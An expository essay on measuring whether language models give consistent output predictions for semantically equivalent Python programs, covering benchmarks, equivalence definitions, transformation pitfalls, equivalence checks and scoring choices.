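# Do language models give consistent predictions about semantically equivalent programs?

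## Predicting what a program outputs, and when two programs are equivalent

One way to find out whether a large language model follows what a piece of code does is to ask it for the code's result without letting it run anything. Here is a short Python function that adds up the even numbers in a list:

```python
def f(nums):
    total = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
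    return total
```

What does `f([1, 2, 3, 4])` return? The loop skips 1 and 3 and adds 2 and 4, so the answer is 6. Here is the same function with one variable renamed:

```python
def f(nums):
    xkqvtz = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            xkqvtz += n
    return xkqvtz
```

A local variable's name doesn't affect what Python computes, so this version also returns 6. A model that answers 6 for the first function and 10 for the second is inconsistent, and we can tell this without knowing the right answer. The example is adapted from *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, 2025), which tested nine models on original programs and rewritten copies of this kind.

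### Output prediction and its two main benchmarks

Output prediction is the task of stating what a given program returns on a given input without running it. The usual prompt shows the function and an unfinished assertion, `assert f([1, 2, 3, 4]) == ??`, and the model fills in the right-hand side. Scoring is automatic: a script puts the answer where the question marks were, runs the line and sees whether the assertion holds. (An answer of 6.0 would pass too, since 6.0 and 6 are equal in Python.)

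A Python interpreter can already determine a program's output perfectly with very little computation. Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this in *CRUXEval* but argue that a good code model should still be able to follow execution, as a strong programmer can. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, give the more practical reason that developers have to predict outputs when they diagnose a failure or restructure code, and may want to rely on a model's predictions. Either way, the task is an imperfect proxy for understanding. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska had human experts read the explanations behind the answers, and report that models trained for code reached correct outputs through flawed reasoning in 10% to 50% of cases.

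Most studies draw their programs from CRUXEval, LiveCodeBench, or both. To build CRUXEval, Gu and colleagues gave Code Llama 34B, an open model from Meta, the names of 69 standard Python operations on strings, dictionaries and lists, and had it write functions that use them, along with test inputs. The model produced 102,000 functions. The researchers then filtered out those that crashed or used floating-point numbers, nontrivial arithmetic, imports or randomness, aiming to keep only programs that a good programmer could work through mentally in about a minute. The benchmark is a random sample of 800 of the remaining functions, each 3 to 13 lines long with a single input.

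CRUXEval's programs are so simple that a wrong answer is hard to blame on arithmetic or length. But plain accuracy on the benchmark no longer separates strong models. GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning scored about 82% in early 2024, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both score 99% in tests by Spiess and colleagues. Small gaps meant little even before scores rose this high, because a model's score varies by around 1.5 points depending on which 800 programs are chosen.

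A correct prediction on one input is also weak evidence that a model understands a program. Spiess and colleagues altered the inputs of 684 of the CRUXEval functions, each in ten ways. GPT-5.2, at its default settings, was right on all ten new inputs for only 56% of the functions, while Gemini 3 Pro was right on all ten for 97%, even though the two models' headline scores were identical.

For *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) collected about 2,000 correct, human-written solutions to LeetCode contest problems. They filtered these much as CRUXEval's functions were filtered, but allowed somewhat longer programs (100 to 500 characters, against 75 to 300). The execution part of the benchmark has 479 samples, each a program with an input. They come from only 85 problems, most of which contribute the maximum of six samples or close to it. The samples are therefore much less independent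 than 479 separate draws would be, and a margin of error that treats them as separate draws will be too narrow.

CRUXEval's functions are all named `f`, while the LeetCode functions in LiveCodeBench have names like `minPossibleSum`, so renaming can remove more information from a LiveCodeBench program.

A model may also have seen the test during training, which is called contamination. Jain and colleagues date every problem so that evaluators can restrict a test to problems newer than the model, and they found that some models' scores dropped sharply on problems released after their training data ended. Dating the problems doesn't rule out contamination in models newer than the problems. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska warn that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Qwen3-Coder may all have trained on LiveCodeBench or overlapping data. A model that remembers the answer to an original program but has to work out the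 answer to a rewritten copy will look inconsistent, even if it can trace both equally well.

### When two programs are equivalent

The weakest useful sense of equivalence covers a single input. Two programs are equivalent on input *i* if they give the same result on *i*, even if their results differ on other inputs. Le, Afshari and Su built a compiler-testing method on this idea in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*. A function containing only `return 6` is equivalent to `f` on the list `[1, 2, 3, 4]` and on few other lists. This sense is enough for scoring one pair of predictions, since both programs return 6, but it would also allow pairs of programs that have nothing else in common.

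Two programs are equivalent on all inputs if they give the same result for every input in an agreed range, so equivalence can depend on the range chosen. Suppose somebody rewrites the loop in `f` as a `while` loop that fetches `nums[0]`, then `nums[1]`, and so on. Both versions give the same results for lists. But given the set `{1, 2, 3, 4}`, the original returns 6 and the rewrite crashes, because the elements of a Python set have no positions.

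Definitions of equivalence also have to cover programs that never finish. In *Partial Contracts Suffice* (2026), two versions are fully equivalent if they terminate on the same inputs and give the same outputs on them. Partial equivalence is looser, and its definitions vary. *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* (2022) requires the same output only where both functions terminate, so a function that never terminates is partially equivalent to every function. *Partial Contracts Suffice* requires the same output wherever the old version terminates, so a new version that runs forever on any of those inputs is not partially equivalent. Output prediction mostly avoids the problem because both benchmarks discard programs that run for more than two seconds.

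Equivalence also depends on what counts as a result. With `print(total)` added inside the loop, `f` still returns 6 but also writes to the screen. The strict standard is observational equivalence. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) defines two programs as equivalent in this sense if swapping one for the other inside any larger program never changes the larger program's observable output. Under that standard, renaming `total` is safe, but renaming the parameter `nums` breaks any call that passes it by name, such as `f(nums=[1, 2, 3, 4])`. Sample calls in *LiveCodeBench* take this form, so renaming the parameter means changing the call too.

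Exceptions, Python's error signals, raise the same issue. Two programs that both crash might count as equivalent only if they raise the same type of exception, or only if the error message matches too. CRUXEval leaves out crashes. Spiess and colleagues gathered inputs that crash CRUXEval's programs and found that predicting the result was much harder for these inputs. GPT-5 Nano, the best of three models, identified the right exception 72% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so 15% of the time.

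No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent, because it would also solve the halting problem, which has no general solution. With such a procedure, you could test whether any program finishes by building a new program that runs it and then runs `f`, and checking whether the new program is equivalent to `f`. Some rewrites are still known to preserve equivalence, because the rules of the language guarantee that a step such as renaming a local variable to an unused name doesn't change the program's behaviour.

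A rewrite of this sort is called a semantics-preserving transformation, and it turns an original program into a variant. Most studies of output prediction make their pairs this way and then run both programs as a check. This check alone doesn't establish full equivalence, and the formal definition in Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's paper requires only that the original and variant agree on a test suite. *EquiBench* (2025) uses 2,400 pairs to test a different task, judging whether two programs are equivalent.

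### Testing without the right answer

Software testers have long checked programs by comparing two outputs with each other instead of comparing each with the correct answer. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed this technique for programs whose output is hard to verify, a difficulty testers call the oracle problem. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. Confirming that a path is the shortest is impractical in a large network. But if every link works in both directions, the distance from *a* to *c* must equal the distance from *c* to *a*. So the tester swaps the endpoints, runs the program again and compares the two distances. If they differ, the program has a bug.

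Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey that Chen co-wrote, define a metamorphic relation as a property that must hold among the outputs for related inputs if the system is correct. A violation indicates a fault without showing which output is the faulty one. For output prediction the relation is plain equality. If *M*(*P*, *x*) is the model's prediction for program *P* on input *x*, and *P′* is a variant of *P*, then

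*M*(*P*, *x*) = *M*(*P′*, *x*).

Researchers in this tradition first used equivalent programs to test compilers. Le and colleagues generate variants of a program that must all behave the same way on a given input, then look for a compiler that makes one of them behave differently. Researchers now use nearly the same set-up with a language model in place of the compiler.

*Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 studies, from 2019 to September 2024, that apply metamorphic testing to models of code. Renaming appears in 86.5% of them, and inserting dead code (code that never runs) in 64.5%. The most common tasks are detecting duplicated code and suggesting method names, at 29% each. The review's list of tasks does not include output prediction.

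Output prediction suits metamorphic testing better than tasks such as summarising or naming a function. A model can give two equivalent programs different summaries or names and both may be fine, whereas only one return value is correct. The oracle problem that motivated Chen and colleagues hardly arises here, since anyone can run a CRUXEval function to get the answer. Comparing predictions for equivalent programs is still useful because it can show that a prediction depends on how the code is written, which a single accuracy score cannot. The comparison also works for code that is hard to run.

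### Consistent is not the same as correct

With one original and one variant there are four possible cases. For the running example, where the true output is 6, they look like this:

| Answer for the original | Answer for the renamed copy | Case | Metamorphic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | consistent and right | passes |
| 10 | 10 | consistent and wrong | passes |
| 6 | 10 | inconsistent, one right | fails |
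| 10 | 4 | inconsistent, none right | fails |

If a model correctly predicts the outputs of two equivalent programs, its predictions are consistent, because there is only one correct value. But consistent predictions can both be wrong. Gu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a function that returns "Half Life" for numbers between 0 and 1000 and "Not found" for the rest. GPT-4 wrongly predicted "Half Life" for 6173. They then split the condition `0 < num < 1000` into two separate comparisons, and GPT-4 got it wrong again. Since the function has only two possible outputs, a second wrong answer from that pair must match the first. Two wrong answers also always agree for any function that returns true or false, so the last row of the table can't occur.

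Orvalho and Kwiatkowska report a case in which a model gave the right output for one of two equivalent programs and the wrong output for the other. Their function `minPossibleSum` returns 1 when called with `n=1` and `target=1`. SemCoder, a model whose training included explaining execution step by step, predicted this correctly, with sound reasoning. When the variable `arr` was renamed `eAJMfVcq`, it gave the wrong answer. Someone who saw only the two predictions could tell that at least one was wrong, but not which.

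(The word "consistency" has another use in this literature. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a score that penalises models for getting a later task right after failing an earlier one in the same chain. That measures agreement between different tasks, not between equivalent programs.)

### What it means for a model to believe an output

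Calling two answers contradictory treats the model as having something like a belief about the program's output. The simplest approach is to take the model's answer as its belief, so a model that replies 6 is counted as believing the output is 6. This is easy to score but fragile because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, a model can respond differently to an identical prompt, sometimes even at settings meant to remove randomness.

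A more robust interpretation defines the model's belief as the distribution of its answers over many repetitions. Suppose a model answers 6 in 70% of runs and 10 in the other 30%, for both the original program and the renamed copy. Its beliefs about the two programs are identical, but if you ask about each program once, the two answers will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Distributions also help distinguish a model that wavers between answers from one that is consistently wrong. Gu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for ten step-by-step answers to every CRUXEval item, and on 54 of the 800 output predictions it was wrong all ten times.

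Alternatively, one can ask the model how sure it is and treat the stated confidence as its belief. The model can then be inconsistent even when its answers match, for example if it answers 6 for both programs but reports 95% confidence for one and 60% for the other.

It is reasonable to be unsure what a program outputs. The code and input fully determine the output, but working it out takes steps, and a reasoner with limited time may not finish. Limited time doesn't justify treating a program and its renamed copy differently, though, because both have the same steps in the same order and so take the same effort to work out.

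A program's output depends on what the code does, and the full code is available to read. A name is only evidence of what the programmer intended, though a hurried reader who sees `total` will guess that the code sums something. Names can also be misleading. One CRUXEval function takes arguments named `prefix` and `s` and tries to strip `s` from the front of `prefix`, the reverse of what the names suggest. GPT-4 predicted the output that the names suggest, and Gu and colleagues suspect that the name `prefix` misled it.

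The argument is weaker for rewrites that make a program take longer to trace. If part of a loop is written out line by line, a reasoner with limited time could reasonably be less sure of the output. Renaming doesn't lengthen the trace, so this reason for lower confidence doesn't apply.

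## Writing equivalent versions of a program and checking them

If a rewrite accidentally changes what a program returns, a model that predicts both outputs correctly will look inconsistent. Such mistakes are common. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, took 39 transformations meant to preserve behaviour from four published projects and applied them to C and C++ functions from open-source software. They checked up to 20 results per transformation by hand and found errors in 23 of the 39. One error was enough to fail a transformation, so this doesn't mean that most of the rewritten functions were wrong. In one failure, the rewrite moved the declaration of a counter `i` inside a `for` loop, so a later loop referred to a variable that no longer existed.

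Some mistakes in writing equivalent programs are specific to Python, and most of these can occur even with a function as small as `f`, which adds up the even numbers in a list.

### Changing names

Researchers use several kinds of replacement name. Here is the line `total += n` with four of them:

```python
uoWIfiQc += n    # random string
Var_1 += n       # numbered placeholder
filename += n    # common elsewhere, irrelevant here
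product += n     # wrong
```

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska replace the names in a program with random strings, and *CODECRASH* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses numbered placeholders. Spiess and colleagues draw replacements from the names in 50 large Python projects, in proportion to how often each occurs, so the new names are familiar words that probably don't fit the program.

All four replacement names remove the hint in `total`, but a random string is also unusual, and `product` gives a false hint. If a model fails with `uoWIfiQc` but succeeds with `filename`, the unusual string is probably causing the failure. If it succeeds with `filename` but fails with `product`, the false hint is probably the cause.

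Renaming a variable is safe if it changes every occurrence in the variable's scope and the new name isn't already in use there. Renaming `total` to `n` makes the loop overwrite the running sum, so `f([1, 2, 3, 4])` returns 8. Naming the variable `len`, after Python's built-in function, does no harm in `f`, but if the loop is later converted to a version that calls `len(nums)`, the program crashes because `len` is now an integer. Calls that pass a renamed parameter by keyword must change too, and code that looks up a variable by its name, for example with `locals()['total']`, fails after that variable is renamed.

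Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, use strict rules because they rewrite whole software projects, where such code could be anywhere. They never rename parameters, functions, loop variables or any variable that the code assigns more than once. Read literally, these rules leave nothing to rename in `f`. The rules are stricter than necessary for a six-line function, because its whole scope is easy to see.

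### Rewriting conditions and loops

Mirroring a comparison swaps its two sides, so `if n % 2 == 0:` becomes `if 0 == n % 2:`. Mirroring an inequality also reverses the operator, so `x < y` becomes `y > x`. This is safe when the order of evaluation doesn't matter, but Python evaluates the left side first, so the result can change if either side modifies something. If `stack` is `[2, 1]`, `stack.pop() < stack.pop()` removes 1, then 2, and evaluates `1 < 2`, which is true. The mirrored `stack.pop() > stack.pop()` removes the numbers in the same order but evaluates `1 > 2`, which is false.

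Swapping the two sides of an addition is riskier, because `"ab" + "cd"` and `"cd" + "ab"` are different strings. Mahmud and colleagues do it only where a type-inference tool can show that both sides have types for which order doesn't matter.

Swapping branches means negating the condition and exchanging the `if` and `else` blocks. Our `f` has no `else`, so Orvalho and Kwiatkowska use a version with an `else` that adds zero:

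```python
if not (n % 2 == 0):
    total += 0
else:
    total += n
```

The negation must cover the whole condition. Without brackets, `a or b` turns into `not a or b`, which negates only `a`. Replacing `not (x > 0)` with `x <= 0` works for ordinary numbers, but not if `x` is Python's not-a-number value. Both `x > 0` and `x <= 0` are then false, so `not (x > 0)` is true. The same problem occurs when comparing two sets if neither contains the other.

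Converting a `for` loop to a `while` loop usually means adding a counter:

```python
def f(nums):
    total = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(nums):
        n = nums[i]
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
        i += 1
    return total
```

This needs a loop body that never skips the last line. Suppose the programmer had written the original loop like this:

```python
for n in nums:
    if n % 2 != 0:
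        continue
    total += n
```

The same conversion puts `i += 1` after `total += n`, so `continue` skips both. On `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, the counter stays at 0 and the program runs forever. On `[2, 4]`, `continue` never runs, so the program correctly returns 6.

Like a set, a generator (an object that produces values one at a time) has no positions, so it also makes the counter version crash. A dictionary is worse, because it can give a wrong answer silently. Given `{0: 2, 1: 3}`, the original loops over the keys 0 and 1 and returns 0, while the rewrite looks up the values 2 and 3 and returns 2. Mahmud and colleagues avoid both problems by using the mechanism that `for` itself relies on:

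```python
def f(nums):
    total = 0
    it = iter(nums)
    while True:
        try:
            n = next(it)
        except StopIteration:
            break
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
    return total
```

Here the loop advances at the start of each pass, so `continue` can't skip that step. Their tool leaves a loop alone if the surrounding code has redefined `iter`, `next` or `StopIteration`. However, the result looks much less like code a person would write.

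Partial loop unrolling takes the last pass or two out of the loop and writes them separately. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska start from the `while` version:

```python
def f(nums):
    total = 0
    i = 0
    while i + 1 < len(nums):
        n = nums[i]
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
        i += 1
    if len(nums) > i:
        n = nums[i]
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
    return total
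```

The line `if len(nums) > i` is needed because without it an empty list makes the program crash at `nums[0]`. A loop body that contains `break` or `continue` can't move out this way, since Python rejects those statements outside a loop. Mahmud and colleagues instead unroll the first pass and keep the copy inside an outer loop, where `break` is still legal.

### Constants, copies and helper functions

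Laneve, Spanò and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Code Understanding in LLMs*, create variants of a program by applying two compiler simplifications in reverse. Each variant is the original program with added clutter that the simplification would remove.

Constant folding replaces an expression with its value when that value is knowable without running the program. In reverse, `f` might become:

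```python
def f(nums):
    k = 1
    total = k - 1
    for n in nums:
        if n % (k + 1) == 0:
            total += n
    return total
```

To decide when folding is allowed, Laneve and colleagues record the value of each variable at each point in the program, as either a known constant or undetermined. An expression folds if its value comes out as a constant. They need a record for each point because a variable can change. In their factorial example, `tmp` is 1 whenever the program tests the loop condition and 2 for part of each pass, so each use folds to the value `tmp` has at that point. Folding can give the wrong value if a variable changes between the assignment and the use, or if the folding uses different arithmetic from Python's. For example, `0.1 + 0.2` is 0.30000000000000004 in Python, not 0.3.

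Copy propagation deals with two variables that store the same value. In reverse, it adds a pointless copy:

```python
for n in nums:
    m = n
    if m % 2 == 0:
        total += m
```

Laneve and colleagues write *m* ~ *n* to mean that *m* and *n* hold the same value, and they track where this is true. Wherever it is true, one name can replace the other, and once no code reads `m`, the assignment to `m` can be removed. If the loop contained `n = n // 2` just after `m = n`, the two variables would no longer match, and replacing `m` with `n` in the last line would add half of each number.

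Extracting a helper moves part of a function into a new function:

```python
def is_even(n):
    return n % 2 == 0

def f(nums):
    total = 0
    for n in nums:
        if is_even(n):
            total += n
    return total
```

The helper must receive everything it reads and hand back everything it changes. `is_even` does. A helper `add(total, n)` that contains only `total += n` doesn't, because it changes its own copy of the number, and `f` then returns 0. (If `total` were a list, the same helper would work, since `+=` alters a list in place.)

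Inlining is the opposite step, replacing a call with the helper's code. It fails when evaluating an argument has a side effect and the helper uses that argument twice. If `double(x)` returns `x + x`, then inlining `double(next(it))` as `next(it) + next(it)` adds two successive items instead of doubling one.

### Dead and duplicated code

A typical piece of dead code is a block under `if False:`. Lam and colleagues insert three kinds of irrelevant code: global variables with the same names as local ones, branches whose condition is never true, and infinitely recursive functions that are never called.

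In Python, adding code that never runs can still change what a function does. Adding `if False: yield` anywhere in `f` makes `f([1, 2, 3, 4])` return a generator object instead of 6, because Python treats any function that contains `yield` as a generator function. Similarly, if `f` reads a constant `DIVISOR` defined outside it, adding `if False: DIVISOR = 3` inside `f` makes `DIVISOR` a local variable with no value, and the function crashes when it tries to read it. So a dead block should assign only to names that appear nowhere else in the function, and should not contain `yield`.

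Duplicated code does run, or at least one copy does. It's safe if running it again changes nothing, or if exactly one copy runs:

```python
total = 0
total = 0
for n in nums:
    if n % 2 == 0:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
```

Repeating `total += n` instead would double the answer to 12, and repeating `total = 0` inside the loop would reset the running sum to zero on every iteration.

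Some additions leave a program equivalent only if we ignore part of what it does, such as printing or crashing. In *HEJ-Robust*, a benchmark of buggy Java programs, Rabbi and Yang (2026) add a line that prints "log", and note that their tests check only return values. They also wrap statements in a block that catches errors. Their example discards any error it catches, so a program that used to crash there might now continue. Mahmud and colleagues' version raises the same error again after catching it.

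### Checking a pair

The ways of checking that two programs are equivalent differ in how much they establish:

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run the benchmark's one input | Same result on that input | Anything that another input would reveal |
| Run many inputs | Same result on all of them | Rare values, and kinds of input nobody thought to generate |
| Solver | Same result on every path it finishes | Longer loops, and code the tool can't model |
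| Machine-checked proof | Same result for all inputs the theorem covers | Whatever the theorem leaves out, and gaps between the formal model and real Python |

Spiess and colleagues run each variant on the original benchmark input as a sanity check, which is enough for scoring a prediction on that input. Four of their rewrites follow NatGen, a 2022 project that trained a code model on rewritten programs. None of the transformations that Hort and colleagues took from NatGen passed their manual check. This is less of a worry for Spiess and colleagues, because they apply the rewrites to short Python functions, and any variant that gives a different answer on the benchmark input fails the sanity check. A single run is too weak when someone reuses the variants with new inputs, or asks a model whether a variant and its original are equivalent on all inputs. For example, the faulty `continue` rewrite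 would pass on `[2, 4]`.

Running both programs on many inputs and comparing the results is called differential testing. *DIFUZZI* (2026) automates it for Python and Java, including writing the input generator. Mahmud and colleagues checked their 14 transformations, one at a time, against about 43,000 existing tests from three projects, and every test kept its outcome. They call this evidence rather than proof, because the tests may never reach the code that matters. Random inputs can also miss differences. If two programs differ on one input in 10,000, then 1,000 random inputs will miss the difference about 90% of the time (0.9999 to the power 1,000 is 0.905). Adding edge cases, such as an empty list, helps.

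A solver can cover many inputs at once. *Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026) describes how the Python tool CrossHair does this. CrossHair calls a function with symbolic arguments, so an integer argument is represented by a formula instead of a number. A solver called Z3 then determines which branches are possible, and later runs explore the ones not yet taken. *Enhancing LLM Code Generation with Ensembles* (2025) describes a CrossHair feature that compares two versions of a function and reports inputs on which they differ.

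Loops are the main obstacle. For `f`, each number in the list can be even or odd, so a list of *k* integers has 2<sup>*k*</sup> paths, and lists of up to ten integers have 2,047 in total. Checking one path covers infinitely many lists, which no amount of testing can do, but no finite set of paths covers lists of every length. *PASDA* (2023) describes replacing code that the rewrite left unchanged with the same unknown function in both programs, so that code doesn't need to be analyzed. This doesn't help when the loop itself has changed.

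To prove that two loops agree for lists of every length, you need a relation that is true at the start, stays true after every pass, and implies equal results at the end. For `f` and its counter-based `while` version on lists, the relation is that both totals are equal and `i` is the number of items the `for` loop has used. Other programs can need a relation that is harder to find. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, asked models about two equivalent versions of a program that draws the Mandelbrot set, which reset the variables `x` and `y` at different moments. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 correctly judged the versions equivalent, but argued that their values of `x` and `y` always match at the top of the outer loop. One run refutes this, because the second time the versions reach that point, one holds (0, 0) and the other (5, 0). The correct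 relation has three cases and must hold in every state, so a single run can't prove it.

A proof assistant can check such an argument mechanically, and *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) requires a certificate from the proof assistant Lean for every transformation it keeps. This is the strongest of the four checks, but it covers only what the theorem states, which may leave out not-a-number values if the theorem is about whole numbers, or printing if it is about return values.

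### Equivalent programs can differ in difficulty

Even if every variant passes a perfect equivalence check, some could still be harder for a model than others, for reasons unrelated to surface features.

On `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, someone tracing the original `f` has to update `n` four times and `total` three times, counting its first value, for a total of 7 updates. The `while` version takes 12 updates because of the counter. The unrolled version takes 11 but has 13 lines of code, compared with 9 for the `while` version. Renaming doesn't change the number of updates or lines.

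Models seem to make more errors when a program takes more steps to run. Spiess and colleagues counted the decisions made inside loops during each run, such as whether to repeat the loop or whether a condition holds. Averaged over 14 models, accuracy was 58.5% on runs with at most one decision and 33.7% on runs with more than 27. The overall correlation was weak, though, and Gemini 3 Pro showed the opposite trend. The comparison is also between different programs, which may differ in other ways. Still, if a model does worse after a loop conversion, extra steps are a plausible explanation.

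Rewrites can also make a task easier. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing* (2024) describes a buggy Java program that the repair model RepairLlama could fix only after a rewrite stored a complicated condition in a variable. The model then just had to negate the variable.

Explaining a fall in accuracy requires a comparison that holds program length or the number of steps constant. For dead code, one control is a neutral comment of the same length in the same place. If the comment lowers accuracy as much as the dead block does, the cause is probably length. For a loop conversion, you can keep the original code and lengthen its input. The original `f` takes 12 updates on a list of seven numbers, four of them even, which matches the converted version on the original input. Another option is to convert in both directions. If accuracy falls when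 `for` becomes `while` and also when `while` becomes `for`, length can't fully explain the fall, because one of those changes usually makes the program shorter.

The choice of baseline also matters. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska convert a `for` loop to a `while` loop before unrolling it, so comparing the result with the original mixes the effects of the two changes. The `while` version is the fairer baseline. Lam and colleagues remove another confounder by passing every original through a tool that parses the code and prints it back, which strips comments and standardises the layout. Otherwise a variant could also differ from its original in spacing. They test renaming, rewritten conditions and irrelevant code separately before combining them. Mahmud and colleagues combine three randomly chosen transformations in each variant. They also outline designs they haven't run, including one that applies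 a single transformation at a time and a "dose" design that rewrites from 10% to 90% of the eligible places.

Many transformations apply to only some programs. Of the 16 that passed the check by Hort and colleagues, four applied to all 2,732 functions in their test set, and some applied only three times. Rabbi and Yang's benchmark has between 7 and 603 cases per transformation. They leave the transformation with 7 cases out of their main claims because one changed answer would move its score by more than 12 points. Scores also depend on whether a study divides by all programs or only by those the transformation applies to. If 300 of 1,000 programs have a loop to unroll and a study divides by 1,000, a model that gets every unrolled program right scores 30%.

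### A checklist for building a variant set

1. Decide which inputs are in range and what counts as a result: the return value only, or also exceptions, printed text and changes to the arguments.
2. Parse and reprint every original, so that originals and variants share a layout.
3. Write down a safety condition for each transformation, and skip any place in the code where you can't confirm it.
4. Make one change per variant. If a change depends on an earlier one, keep the intermediate version as the baseline.
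5. Run each pair on the benchmark's input and on many others. Give each program a fresh copy of the input, because the first may alter it, and compare types as well as values, since Python treats `True` and `1` as equal.
6. Use a solver or a proof if you plan to claim equivalence on all inputs.
7. Read about 20 variants per transformation yourself.
8. Record how many programs each transformation could apply to, how many variants you made and how many failed the checks. Compare variants only with the originals they came from.
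9. Record the length of each program and the number of steps it takes on the test input, and include controls matched on both.
10. Add some semantics-changing edits, small rewrites that do alter the output. Otherwise a model could look perfectly consistent by ignoring every change.

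## Collecting predictions and scoring their consistency

After checking a set of program pairs, a researcher has to ask a model about each program, extract a prediction from the response, and turn the predictions into a score. Choices at each step can make the same model look more or less consistent.

### Direct answers, written steps and hidden reasoning

A prompt can ask the model to answer immediately or to trace the program in writing first. Reasoning models can also work through the problem in hidden text before responding. Lam and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the original programs from both benchmarks, and it scored 69% with immediate answers and 92% with written traces. A consistency figure for GPT-4o therefore means little unless we know which method it used.

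Written reasoning can help a model only if it comes before the answer. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska asked models to complete the assertion and explain their reasoning, without specifying which should come first. In the sample responses they print, SemCoder traces the program and then answers, while GPT-5.2 answers first and explains afterwards. Asked for the largest product of any group of numbers from `[-4, -5, -4]`, GPT-5.2 answered 80 before listing the products. The correct answer is 20. So the same prompt can lead one model to reason before answering and another to answer directly.

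Comparing models at their default settings may mean comparing one model's direct answers with answers another model reached after reasoning. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.2*, the model's reasoning effort ranges from "none" to "xhigh" and defaults to "none". Unless users change this setting, GPT-5.2 does no hidden reasoning before answering questions sent through the API.

A response that hits the length limit before reaching an answer contains no prediction, so a variant that merely takes longer to work through can look like one that the model gets wrong. Lam and colleagues allowed 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) for a direct answer, 2,000 for written steps and 20,000 for the reasoning model o3-mini. At its high setting, o3-mini reached the 20,000 limit on at least one original CRUXEval program. Its average response grew from about 1,300 tokens to 2,200 when the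 researchers combined their structural rewrites.

### The prompt, the conversation and the temperature

The prompt should be identical for the original and the variant, apart from the program and any names in the call that had to change. Its wording also affects what the comparison can show. The standard CRUXEval prompt calls for a literal value and doesn't mention errors, so a model that predicts a crash has no obvious way to report it. Spiess and colleagues added an instruction to give the exception's type and message, with one worked example. This removed most of the failures on inputs that crash the program. GPT-5.2 identified the right exception 81% of the time instead of 15%, and Gemini 3 Pro 98% instead of 49%.

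Allowing exceptions can also make predictions worse. A prompt that allowed exceptions and asked the model to track types lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy on the ordinary benchmark inputs, none of which cause a crash, from 99% to 76%. Across ordinary and altered inputs together, GPT-5.2 wrongly predicted an exception in about 4% of the cases it had previously got right. Spiess and colleagues could not explain the other new errors. The 23-point gap between two reasonable prompts is larger than many effects of rewriting a program, so figures from studies with different prompts aren't directly comparable.

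Each program needs its own conversation, as in the study by Spiess and colleagues. If a model sees the renamed copy just after answering for the original, it may detect the resemblance and repeat its answer. The comparison would then test whether the model can recognise equivalent programs, or just whether it repeats earlier answers.

Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. At 0, the model always takes the most likely token. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so can convert randomness within each question into larger differences between questions.

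In consistency tests, temperature 0 can magnify tiny changes in a model's probabilities. Suppose a model giving direct answers puts 51% on 6 and 49% on 10 for an original program, and the reverse for its renamed copy. At temperature 0 it answers 6 for the original and 10 for the copy every time, so it looks completely inconsistent even though each probability changed by only two percentage points. At temperature 1, where it samples answers according to its own probabilities, its answers for the two programs differ about half the time, but so do two answers about the same program.

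Temperature 0 still makes sense if people will use the model that way. Otherwise it's better to keep the normal temperature and ask several times or, for direct answers, to read the token probabilities if the provider reveals them. Temperature settings and token probabilities aren't always available; for example, OpenAI allows them for GPT-5.2 only when its reasoning effort is "none".

### Reading the answer

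To find the prediction in a response, Spiess and colleagues' script looks for an assertion whose left-hand side matches the question. It evaluates the right-hand side as Python, so differences in quotation marks and spacing don't matter. A response with several matching assertions counts as correct if any of them is correct. The researchers chose this rule because some models answered correctly and then kept writing explanations or further examples.

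This rule is lenient, since a response that asserted both 6 and 10 would pass. It also doesn't specify which of the two answers to compare with the answer for the variant. Computing the agreement rate requires exactly one prediction per response, so the researcher has to decide in advance which assertion to use, such as the first or the last.

Some responses contain no readable prediction and need a separate count, because two unreadable responses are not evidence of consistent predictions. If renaming a variable produces more of them, the model has failed to follow the answer format, which is different from predicting another output.

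### Second chances

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska told a model when its prediction was wrong and let it try again until it was right, five minutes had passed, or it had used about five rounds. SemCoder and Mistral got only one attempt because they don't support longer exchanges. This is a reasonable way to test whether feedback helps, but it no longer measures the model's initial prediction, because the feedback contains information about the answer.

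When a function returns only true or false, telling the model that its prediction is wrong reveals the right answer. In one of the study's examples, GraniteCode predicted that "a" is an acronym of the words "an" and "apple". After being told that this was incorrect, it switched to the only other option. Its new explanation gave the first letters of the two words as "an" instead of "aa", yet the paper presents the new answer as a correct prediction based on sound reasoning.

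On LiveCodeBench, 19% of Llama 3.2's correct predictions and 9% of GPT-5.2's took more than one attempt and had reasoning that the experts judged sound. Retries also hide inconsistency. A model that gets the original program right on its first attempt and the variant right on its fourth passes on both, although its first answers contradicted each other. Saving every attempt and computing consistency from the first avoids this problem.

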